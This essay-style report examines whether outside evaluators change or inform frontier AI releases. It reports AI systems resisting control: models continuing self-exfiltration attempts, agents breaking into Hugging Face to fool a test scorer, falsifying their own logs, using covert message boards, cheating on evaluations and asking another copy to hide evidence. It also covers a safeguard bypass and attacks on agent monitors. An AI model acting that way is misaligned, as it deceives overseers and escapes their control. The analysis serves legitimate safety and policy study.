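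It is hard to know how much credit Apollo deserves. Anthropic didn't release the version Apollo had warned about, but developers routinely improve early versions. Anthropic also says Apollo's findings largely matched its own. If so, it would probably have made the same fix without Apollo, although Apollo's blunt warning may have made the problem seem more urgent.

The same system card shows that a known fault doesn't always prevent a release. When Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's control, it would generally continue. Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late in training, so the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic reasoned that the model rarely started such attempts and that the company's security would stop them. That judgement may have been sound, but Anthropic both set the standard and decided that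 the model had met it.

METR had a narrower job at OpenAI later in 2025. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and alter, so it couldn't take the model back if something went wrong. To see what a criminal might achieve, its researchers trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and METR reviewed their method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR counts eight, including five of the urgent ones. The difference may come from the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR regarded as only partly addressed.

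Some of these changes clearly improved the evidence. OpenAI fixed a biology test that had overstated models' abilities and reran it on all the models. It also added laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes to the training data, to give the model better practice at spotting errors. But METR describes changes only to OpenAI's experiments, not to the model that people could download. OpenAI did not adopt METR's one recommendation for an extra safeguard.

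The terms of the review made a bigger effect unlikely. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and the review covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded any that needed a longer investigation. OpenAI also said it had internal thresholds for deciding when a model was highly dangerous in biology or chemistry, but it wouldn't tell METR what they were. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the danger better, but it didn't know what result would have stopped the release.

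The review may still have been worthwhile even though the release went ahead. If the improved tests had produced an alarming result, OpenAI might have held the model back, and METR made it more likely that such a result would be found.

An outside finding clearly did affect the availability of Claude Fable 5, though only after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon found a way round the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for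 everyone.

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It says several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports Anthropic's objection that nobody had shown it a broad way around its safeguards. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The government then lifted the controls, and Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban* noted that the underlying model hadn't fundamentally changed.

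Apollo reported a record rate of deception in Claude Opus 4 and advised against any deployment, but it had no power to stop the release, which was not visibly delayed. By contrast, Amazon's researchers reported something that Anthropic considered routine, a government acted on their report, and the model it concerned was unavailable for weeks. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that a finding changes a release mainly when somebody with power over the company acts on it, regardless of how serious the finding is.

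The change may not have made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right about the vulnerabilities, the new classifier mostly inconvenienced programmers, and the harm avoided (H in the formula) was close to zero. However, Anthropic had a strong incentive to describe the episode that way.

Later in June the government influenced a launch before most customers could use the models. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, along with the models' capabilities. At the officials' request, it gave the models first to a small group of partners, around 20 government-approved organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, while everyone else waited. OpenAI still expected to release them widely within weeks. It didn't name any test result that had prompted the request. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to have been the reason, because it was broadly reassuring.

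### Models that companies held back themselves

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

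OpenAI held back a new model that was better at finishing its work, which is evidence against the view that a company always releases a model once it has paid for it. But Beaumont credits OpenAI's staff with the decision and mentions no outside test, so the case doesn't show that outside evaluators can stop a release.

Outsiders may still have affected the decision less directly. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had accessed government websites without permission. Its president was due at a White House event the day after the announcement. A company under close public scrutiny may hold itself to a stricter standard than it would in private. That pressure comes from incidents, journalists and politicians, and only partly from evaluators.

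Anthropic also slowed down that autumn. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by early September the company had become the second leading company to reveal a pause in some of its advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. He explained that Anthropic wanted to improve the classifiers that detect misuse, because "we found they were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring. If Barnes is right that internal use is especially hard to give up, this limit is more surprising than the pause in releases.

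Accounts of the announcement differ about what Anthropic delayed for six weeks. Johnson says it was the release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says it was the start of training for the next model, which moved from November to January, and that Amodei called this a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. The Scripps version fits better with Amodei's own statement, which gave no fixed length for the pause in releases. The difference matters because only the pause in releases resulted from a safeguard failing a test.

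These are all delays, and nobody has said that the companies will abandon the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which reports the pauses, also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it seems.

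It may soon be hard to tell a company's own findings from an outsider's. When Amodei wrote "we found", METR staff were already working inside Anthropic. There is no sign that they discovered the problem with the classifiers. But when evaluators work alongside the people they evaluate, a concern may pass through several conversations before anyone writes it down.

### How the four claims fare

The cases differ in what changed, and in whose finding or request led to the change.

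| Case | What changed | Who prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic made the model less obedient to harmful instructions before release | Apollo and Anthropic's own tests found the same fault |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | OpenAI's tests; no reported change to the model | METR and other outside reviewers |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Availability and safeguards, after release | Amazon's researchers, then the US government |
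| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | First users, and the date of wide release | The US government, citing no published finding |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release date | OpenAI's own researchers |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Release dates and employees' use | Anthropic's own findings |

Companies would probably release most of their models eventually without any outside testing. They did so in the past, and no company in these cases gave up a model because of what an outsider found. The few exceptionally dangerous models, which matter most, might be different.

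The claim that companies would release their models on the same date is less certain. It seems to hold for evaluators acting alone, since no evaluator's report is publicly known to have changed a launch date. It did not hold when the US government asked OpenAI to wait. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own delays don't count against the claim, because the companies might have made them without evaluators.

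Outside testing is most likely to affect safeguards, because a company can often add one without losing much time or money. Anthropic wouldn't have trained that particular classifier in June 2026 if Amazon's researchers hadn't found the bypass. Nobody knows how many smaller fixes companies have made quietly before a launch. A defender who claims that companies would keep exactly the same safeguards without outside testing therefore goes beyond the evidence.

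The claim about users proved wrong twice in one month, each time because a government had the power to restrict access or because a company wanted to stay on good terms with that government. A private evaluator can't restrict access, and companies don't have the same wish to stay on good terms with it.

### "Never blocked, postponed or constrained"

Alfour claims that no outside evaluation has ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before deployment. The Fable 5 case is consistent with this, because the model was already on sale when the government intervened. But it refutes the broader claim that people may remember, that outside findings never constrain a model.

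GPT-5.6 comes closer, because most users had to wait for it and the first users needed the government's approval. An outside evaluation delayed the wide release if officials or their testers assessed the models before asking for the limits, but not if officials were simply being cautious after hearing OpenAI's presentation. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with either explanation.

The gpt-oss review changed how OpenAI tested the model, which isn't what Alfour means by constraining it. Anthropic fixed a serious fault that Apollo had reported in Claude Opus 4, but says it had also seen the fault on its own. Supporters of evaluation would also cite UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos. But Anthropic had said that Mythos was very expensive to run and that it wanted to make the model more efficient before any general release, so safety may not have been the only reason for waiting.

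Alfour can fairly say that nobody has documented a clear case of an evaluator delaying a release. Alfour's "ever" goes too far, because an evaluator that had caused a delay might be forbidden to say so. The lack of documented cases is still some evidence for Alfour's claim, because evaluators have good reason to publicise such a success, and after three years one might expect at least one of them to have got permission.

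### Why the public record leaves the question open

To measure the effect of outside testing, a researcher would want pairs of similar models, one tested by outsiders and the other not. Companies don't produce such pairs. They choose which evaluators see which models, and the largest companies now rarely release an important model without showing it to an outside evaluator.

Simply comparing tested models with untested ones could be badly misleading. Suppose companies finish ten powerful models and ten modest ones (these numbers are invented). Outsiders test eight of the powerful models and two of the modest ones. The companies delay half of the powerful models and none of the modest ones, whether or not outsiders have tested them. Four of the ten tested models will then be late, compared with one of the ten untested models. Outside testing will seem to make a delay four times as likely,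 although it had no effect.

The opposite error is also possible. If companies invite outsiders mainly when they expect a good result, few tested models will run into trouble, and the testing will look pointless even if it would have done a lot of good with other models.

Influence may also spread between companies. Amodei says that when people tell other employers they joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those employers almost always become more interested in adopting that practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates say this because they want to fit in. If Amodei is right, METR's work with Anthropic could improve a release at a company that has never worked with METR. Comparing the two companies would miss that effect because both would have changed.

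Some changes are never made public, because a company that fixes a fault before launch has little reason to disclose that the fault existed or that someone else found it. METR's account of the gpt-oss review originally compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, to show how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but outsiders would need such a comparison to judge whether METR had made a difference.

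Some changes prompted by outside scrutiny would not be visible in the released model. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI fixed them, it may have made its internal use of AI safer without changing any product or launch date.

Government testing is becoming harder to follow too. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI's successor had stopped releasing its reports. The Associated Press reports that the successor has no permanent leader and that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases suggest that governments change releases more than private evaluators do, so the public is learning less about the testing that probably has the most influence.

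Expecting a test may also change what a company does before the test takes place. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards. It was also working closely with US officials, who were developing a new approach to the security of advanced AI. Anthropic may have been worried about the model's hacking ability and would have added the staff anyway, or it may have known that officials and other companies' researchers would soon try to break the safeguards. In the second case, scrutiny improved the release before any outsider had tested the model, and an evaluator who then found nothing wrong would appear to have achieved nothing. A less conscientious company might instead train its model to do well on the tests, which would change the release without making it safer.

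Companies could make it easier to judge whether outside scrutiny changed a release. The Claude Opus 4 system card quotes Apollo's advice at length, and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss lists the recommendations it received and which ones it followed. A company could go further and record, before an outside report arrives, the faults it knows about, the fixes it has planned and its intended launch date. The evaluator could keep a dated copy and publish it after the release. Readers would then know whether the company already knew about a reported fault and whether the launch date had moved. They still wouldn't know what the company had done earlier because it expected an evaluation.

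## What outside scrutiny reveals that would otherwise stay unknown

An evaluation that changes nothing about a release can still be worth doing if people learn something from it. But an evaluator deserves credit only for what people wouldn't have learned anyway, and those outside a frontier company have other sources of information.

### What people would learn without an evaluator

Companies disclose a fair amount themselves, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), the chatbots' safeguards held at first, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the tests, then planned hearings.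 But the results came late, and OpenAI pointed out that GAO had tested an old version of ChatGPT months earlier.

When a model does harm, victims and journalists may also reveal what happened, without an evaluator's help. Hugging Face itself announced on 16 July that it had been broken into, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. Journalists later found that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate without permission, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

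An evaluator that tests a model before release may still get results to people earlier. It may also see things that customers never will, such as the model's raw reasoning or records of what it did inside the company. And it can judge the company's evidence without having a model to sell.

The benefit of an early warning lasts only until someone else would have found the fault. If a warning avoids two units of harm a month, and users would have noticed the fault six weeks after the evaluator reported it, the evaluator gets credit for three units, however long people go on benefiting from the warning.

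Evaluators with non-public access can add more lasting knowledge, because they can learn things that users may never discover. When METR (2025) evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI review of the model's reasoning to help determine that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. An ordinary customer couldn't have done either check. The checklist still depended on OpenAI's word, so METR's contribution there was its own opinion of whether the answers were believable.

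### When a test delays the release

Barnes worries about what a company does while a release is delayed. She told 80,000 Hours that she didn't want an arbitrarily large gap between the models companies have internally and the models that anyone has meaningfully overseen.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and plans to start training a stronger one on 1 June. If it releases the first model on 1 April, outside experts have two months to find something alarming and object to the next training run. If testing delays the release until 1 July, the company's staff can use the model all spring, and training of the stronger model starts before the public sees the weaker one. The delay protects customers from the first model, but outsiders lose their chance to object to the second before its training begins.

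This argument is right about that case, but it depends on the evaluator staying silent until launch. An evaluator that can publish as soon as it finds something may inform people sooner than a release would have. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol appeared on 26 June, while most customers were still waiting for the model. The delay also does less harm if the company stops training stronger models in the meantime, or limits its own use of the finished model, as Anthropic did in November.

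Testing models earlier, as Barnes prefers, would avoid this problem, and the Hugging Face incident supports doing so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. A pre-deployment evaluation would therefore not have covered that model, and no customer would have discovered its faults.

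### GPT-5.6 Sol: a failed measurement that was still news

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol with more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. The lower estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and the higher one is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

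OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, as R&D World noted. METR added a sense of scale by comparing the model with others it had tested and by showing that the cheating could spoil a standard measurement. A company can't easily make that comparison itself, because METR's tests also cover its competitors' models.

OpenAI told customers that it had put the models and safeguards through its "most extensive evaluation period yet". That may well be true, but readers would not learn from it that an outside evaluator had failed to get a usable number.

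Other researchers could have run similar tasks after the general release and noticed the cheating, so METR's main contribution on this point was to find it early. METR also had information that they couldn't have got from the product. OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw that the model often reasoned about the test it was taking. Without METR's report, people outside OpenAI would have learned of these things only if the company chose to disclose them.

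METR's reassuring conclusion rested largely on OpenAI's benchmark scores, so it was an independent opinion of OpenAI's evidence. An independent measurement would have been more informative, but readers still got more than they would have had from OpenAI alone.

### What six days at OpenAI added

By the end of July the public knew the outline of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had explained that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke in for resources that might help them complete an internal test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

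Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, gave much more detail the following month. They had over 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate. About 700 of these joined the attack.

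They also explained the motive more clearly. The agents mostly wanted to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing the answers. This matters for preventing a repeat, because storing the answers somewhere safer might stop agents from stealing them but wouldn't do much about agents that try to deceive whatever is judging them.

Many of the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the investigators found only small-scale falsifications. Platformer also pointed out that a search of the transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent even briefly considering telling a human about the hacking.

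Perhaps the most telling fact, given in a footnote, is that several OpenAI researchers told the investigators these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. So people inside the company knew of a warning sign about two months before the attack. OpenAI had described some earlier incidents in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, but the footnote shows how long a company can know about such behaviour before the public does. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have improvised similar boards, and link to a UK AISI report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber testing.

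We can't know exactly how much of this would have stayed secret without the investigators. OpenAI published its own report, which their work partly informed, and it might have disclosed many of the same facts unprompted. The investigators did at least give readers a second account from people with no stake in OpenAI's reputation, including an unusually frank description of what they themselves might have got wrong.

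The investigators had good data by the end. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196, some overlapping, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it.

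The analysis was less reliable, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that took a while to notice, such as leaving a lot of data out of a figure. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to check, it suggested that the first might have made the act sound too worrying, since the agent responsible had the approval of other agents on the message board. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

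They also didn't examine large questions outside the agreed scope: how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. METR has said that a full outside investigation would try to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs, and The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". That was her personal view, and the investigation can't establish whether this warning might be the last. But she had read evidence that almost nobody else outside OpenAI had seen.

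### How companies use their own models

Customers are even less able to find out what AI agents do inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

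*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter Secure AI Now, lists some of what the companies told METR. Google said its staff used AI in almost all work that involved writing code. OpenAI said AI assistance was now part of its day-to-day research. AI agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required people to oversee what the agents did.

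A company might willingly disclose that it makes heavy internal use of its coding model, since that is good advertising. It has much less reason to announce that it has no strict rule about supervising its agents. METR's access to all four companies also let it report what even a very open company could not have disclosed about the other three.

METR's report came out on 19 May, two months after the period it covered. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months later. The attack was close enough to what METR had described to make the warning look reasonable, though it wasn't quite the same kind of event. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, so the attack also shows that a warning may achieve little by itself.

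METR's attacks on the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents exposed new weaknesses, so the companies probably learned something too. Barnes's impression that companies already know what METR finds seems less likely to be true of their defences, because a determined outsider may try something the designers hadn't thought of.

The company's own risk reports need another kind of check. METR's *Updates* list five reviews of such reports from Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, covering sabotage, misalignment and the risks of automating AI research. These reviews are useful mainly because Anthropic has an obvious interest in concluding that its risks are low, and readers who lack its evidence would otherwise have to take that conclusion on trust or ignore it. Their value can't lie in speed, since METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report in May, and parts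 of the August report in October and November.

### Who used the findings

It is easy to show that officials heard about this work, but harder to show that they used it. Somebody uses a finding when they act on it, for example by demanding documents or changing a decision, not when they only quote it in a speech.

Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI is the best candidate for a case in which someone used an outside evaluator's findings. Hawley wrote to Altman in September that he was launching it in response to findings from OpenAI's internal investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and wanted documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October. METR can claim some indirect credit, since its work partly informed OpenAI's report. But Hawley might have opened the same investigation if OpenAI had written the report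 without METR.

Congress was interested in the incident before METR published anything about it. About a week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Senator Maria Cantwell cited it to argue for strong federal testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI's own disclosure was enough to draw that interest. The later reports made a smaller but real contribution by giving legislators more specific things to ask about.

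METR and Apollo testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. In his written statement, Painter wrote that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). At the hearing, he told senators that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators couldn't have learned that from OpenAI's first account in July.

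Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told senators that models were already knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months", Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people couldn't fully understand. There had been public hints of this even earlier. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that she had noticed odd shorthand and broken sentences in about ten examples of o1's reasoning that OpenAI had published. But a senator was unlikely to spot that in a system card, and Hobbhahn could explain why it mattered.

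The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would pull ahead if America slowed down. Several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting of AI incidents, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

Hawley used the occasion to promote a law that would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes that he had set out the proposal in a newspaper article the day before, so it shouldn't be counted as a result of the testimony. METR's August report could still have influenced him, though nothing he is reported to have said shows that it did.

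Evaluations from Britain have reached Congress too. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee in June, cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5. The testimony only mentions the evaluation, and Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members make the models.

The clearest case of a government acting on a test is still the American decision to lift controls on Claude Fable 5 after CAISI tested the new safeguards. CAISI was part of the government and could report directly to the people deciding. None of the lawmakers' actions described here depended as clearly on work by METR or Apollo, perhaps because nobody in government had the job of following up on that work. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident. As far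 as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent.

### What a clean result can't show

Nearly all the useful findings above show that something happened or that a model can do something. When testers find nothing, the evidence is much weaker, because they may not have found the right way to ask.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test of hacking ability in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An evaluator who published the first figure would have reported the test result accurately but greatly understated the model's ability.

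This matters less if the worry is that criminals will misuse a model. Evaluators then only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its abilities, which is difficult but possible in principle. If the worry is that a model will act on its own, evaluators would have to find abilities that it might use without human help. They can place it in situations where it could misbehave and seems to be unobserved. If it misbehaves, they have learned something important, but if it doesn't, the model may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

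The same paper also questions whether tests of current models can reliably forecast what later ones will do. That is a problem for METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied partly on the long-term trend. A trend may be a reasonable guide to an ordinary new model, but it can't identify the unusual one that jumps ahead of it, which an evaluation is supposed to catch. The scores OpenAI shared were better evidence against such a jump, although they came from the company about to release the model.

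### When reassurance is worse than no news

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught and reported it. OpenAI also says it avoids training models to make their reasoning look innocent, which would teach them to hide their intentions. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

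A test that finds nothing wrong could raise the expected harm from a model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 60% chance that a model behaves well, a 30% chance that it misbehaves openly, and a 10% chance that it misbehaves and hides it. Open misbehaviour would do 10 units of harm, because the company would notice and stop it, while hidden misbehaviour would do 100. The test catches all the open misbehaviour and none of the hidden kind. If it finds nothing, the overall chance of misbehaviour falls from 40% to about 14%, but the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises from 10% to about 14%. The expected harm therefore rises from 13 units to about 14.

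With other numbers, such as a 2% initial chance of hidden misbehaviour, finding nothing would lower the expected harm. So anyone reading a clean result needs some idea of how well models can hide misbehaviour. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't show this, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Bad news can still be valuable if people understand it. A result has negative value when people would have made better decisions without it, usually because they trusted a test too much.

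In the earlier example, there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which a good test would find half the time and a poor one 10% of the time. Suppose the ability would do 100 units of harm, and an official can prevent this entirely with a precaution that has downsides equal to 15 units of harm. Without a test, the official should take the precaution, because 15 is less than the expected harm of 20.

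| Invented case | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, correctly understood | 15 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Poor test, correctly understood | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Poor test, mistaken for a good one | 15 | 18.3 | −3.3 |
| Same mistake, but the precaution costs 25 | 20 | 18.5 | 1.5 |

An official who knows the test was poor keeps the precaution after a clean result, so the test does no harm. An official who mistakes it for a good test thinks the risk has fallen to 11%, drops the precaution, and is worse off than if nobody had tested the model. In the second case, the term I in the formula for net value would be negative, even though the evaluator reported its result truthfully.

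In the last row, the official makes the same mistake about the same poor test, yet the test does some good. When the precaution costs 25 units, it isn't worth taking before the test, so the official has no precaution to drop after a clean result. The test therefore can't do harm, and it helps on the rare occasions when it finds something.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have helped one reader and harmed another. If a bank was never going to restrict its use of the model, METR's broadly reassuring conclusion did it no harm, and the bank might have learned from the report to check the model's work for cheating. But a bank may have made itself less safe if it had planned to keep the model away from important systems and dropped that plan because METR had tested the model.

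## Whether outside checks reassure too much and weaken demand for binding rules

A bank that drops a precaution because METR tested a model is trusting that one model too much, while a legislator who drops a bill for the same reason also affects every later model. Both mistakes add to the harm that outside scrutiny does by lending legitimacy, but showing that they happen requires different evidence for each.

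Critics predict that companies will advertise outside tests, that the evaluators' caveats will get lost before they reach the public, and that people will then be less careful with the tested models than the results justify. Defenders expect most caveats to reach the public and most readers to discount company publicity anyway.

Critics predict that outside testing will make voters and officials see less need for legislation. Defenders expect it to provide a model for legislation and reasons to pass it.

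Critics who say that outside checks reassure people too much and weaken demand for binding rules could be right about only one of these claims. For example, a senator might understand how little a test proves and still find it a convenient reason to oppose a bill.

### What happens to the caveats

Companies have been fairly good at including evaluators' caveats in their system cards. OpenAI disclosed that ARC had limited access to GPT-4, and it disclosed the outside recommendations on gpt-oss that it had not followed. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, despite the likely bad publicity.

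Shorter texts omit more of the caveats. When OpenAI advertised its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, it did not mention METR's failed measurement. Written testimony to Congress cited UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 but did not discuss it. CAISI's successor no longer releases its reports, so people may learn only that it ran a test, without any of the caveats.

Journalists can restore the caveats. Tom's Guide, a consumer publication, reported that METR assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and that METR's summary explicitly did not assess the model's alignment. It also reported that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. But the article was about the weaknesses of outside evaluation, where such details are most expected, and a short news item about a launch has less room for them.

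These few examples suggest that caveats survive in documents written for specialists but often disappear elsewhere. To find out how often, someone would have to collect every public mention of an evaluator over a year or so and count how many kept the main caveat.

Even when a caveat disappears, people may not trust the model more. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated financial advice, reviews earlier research on certificates and finds mixed results. Seals on shopping websites increased trust and eased customers' worries. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, and an older one whose participants may not have understood the label. Another idea in this research is that labels raise trust mainly when a system seems less trustworthy to begin with. If that holds for AI, a company with a poor reputation has the most to gain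 from an evaluator's name.

Most people who use ChatGPT have probably never heard of METR, so its name can't reassure them much. Officials, journalists and corporate buyers are more likely to know it, but studies of ordinary consumers reveal little about how these groups would react.

### Frightening results can be good publicity

Critics usually worry about favourable findings, but Anton Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming ones can help a company too. A model that can scheme or find security flaws must be quite capable, so a worrying evaluation supports a developer's claim to be close to human-level AI. Companies can encourage such results by deciding who gets access, and can feature the most striking ones in their system cards. Alarming results also bring evaluators more attention. Leicht points out that a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs makes almost as good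 a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%.

Readers then interpret the same result in opposite ways. Someone already worried about scheming takes it as proof that the model can scheme, and a sceptic replies that the testers told it to. Anthropic made a version of the sceptic's objection to Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4. While people disagree this much about what a result means, they will struggle to agree on which result should stop a release.

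Leicht worries most that everyone is getting used to doing nothing about evaluators' warnings. An evaluator publishes a disturbing result, the company releases the model, and no disaster follows. He imagines that if people later debate whether companies should have to obey these warnings, opponents will say that evaluators were worried about o1 too, and that it did no harm.

Leicht thinks that if evaluators' results show that current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he thinks the dramatic presentation is overblown and will give people reason to discount the next warning. When he wrote the essay, around the time of o1, he believed the results only showed where the technology was heading. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is harder to say that the concerns are all about later models.

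The break-in fits part of Leicht's argument. METR's warning in May 2026 about agents inside the companies had little visible effect, but the July break-in led to a Senate hearing within three months. People still reacted to danger, but much more strongly to an incident than to an assessment. They may have grown used to alarming assessments, as Leicht would predict, or a real attack may be easier to understand.

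Leicht proposes that every important evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. If evaluators feel that this goes beyond their job, another body could make the recommendation. People could later check whether anyone had really raised a false alarm. Apollo gave almost exactly this kind of recommendation for Claude Opus 4, and its advice remains unusually easy to judge. But if a company ignores clear advice and nothing bad happens, that can speed up the process he fears. Apollo mostly avoided that problem because Anthropic changed the model before releasing it.

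### What polluting factories show about auditors

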